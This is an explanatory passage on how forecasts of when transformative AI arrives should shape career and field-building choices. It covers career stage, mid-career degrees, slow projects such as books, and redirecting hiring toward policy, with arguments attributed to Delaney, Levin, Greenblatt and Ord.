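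Career stage matters for similar reasons. Delaney recommends that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focus more on very short timelines, and that secondary school pupils focus more on long ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. An official already writing employment law can add a reporting duty next year, while a pupil has no such power now but might lead the ministry by 2040.

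People in the middle of their training have a harder choice. Levin gives the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make someone 40% more effective each year afterwards. The degree is worthwhile under Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions will be made, but not after Levin adjusts for leverage, because the student would miss the years in which he thinks her work matters most. But a degree is fairly flexible, and he considers it a better investment for someone planning for later AI than research aimed at one distant scenario.

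Slow projects can still make sense for people well suited to them. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain her best option about half the time once she accounts for AI timelines. A researcher who gives short timelines a 70% chance would have to discount the book far more, and should probably publish its central argument as an article first.

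The field can also respond to new forecasts through hiring instead of asking everyone to change jobs. If the odds moved from 30/40/30 to 70/20/10, two of the four theorists in the example would in principle have to become policy specialists. Retraining them could take up much of a short timeline, so it would usually be better to keep them in their roles and hire the next two people for policy.
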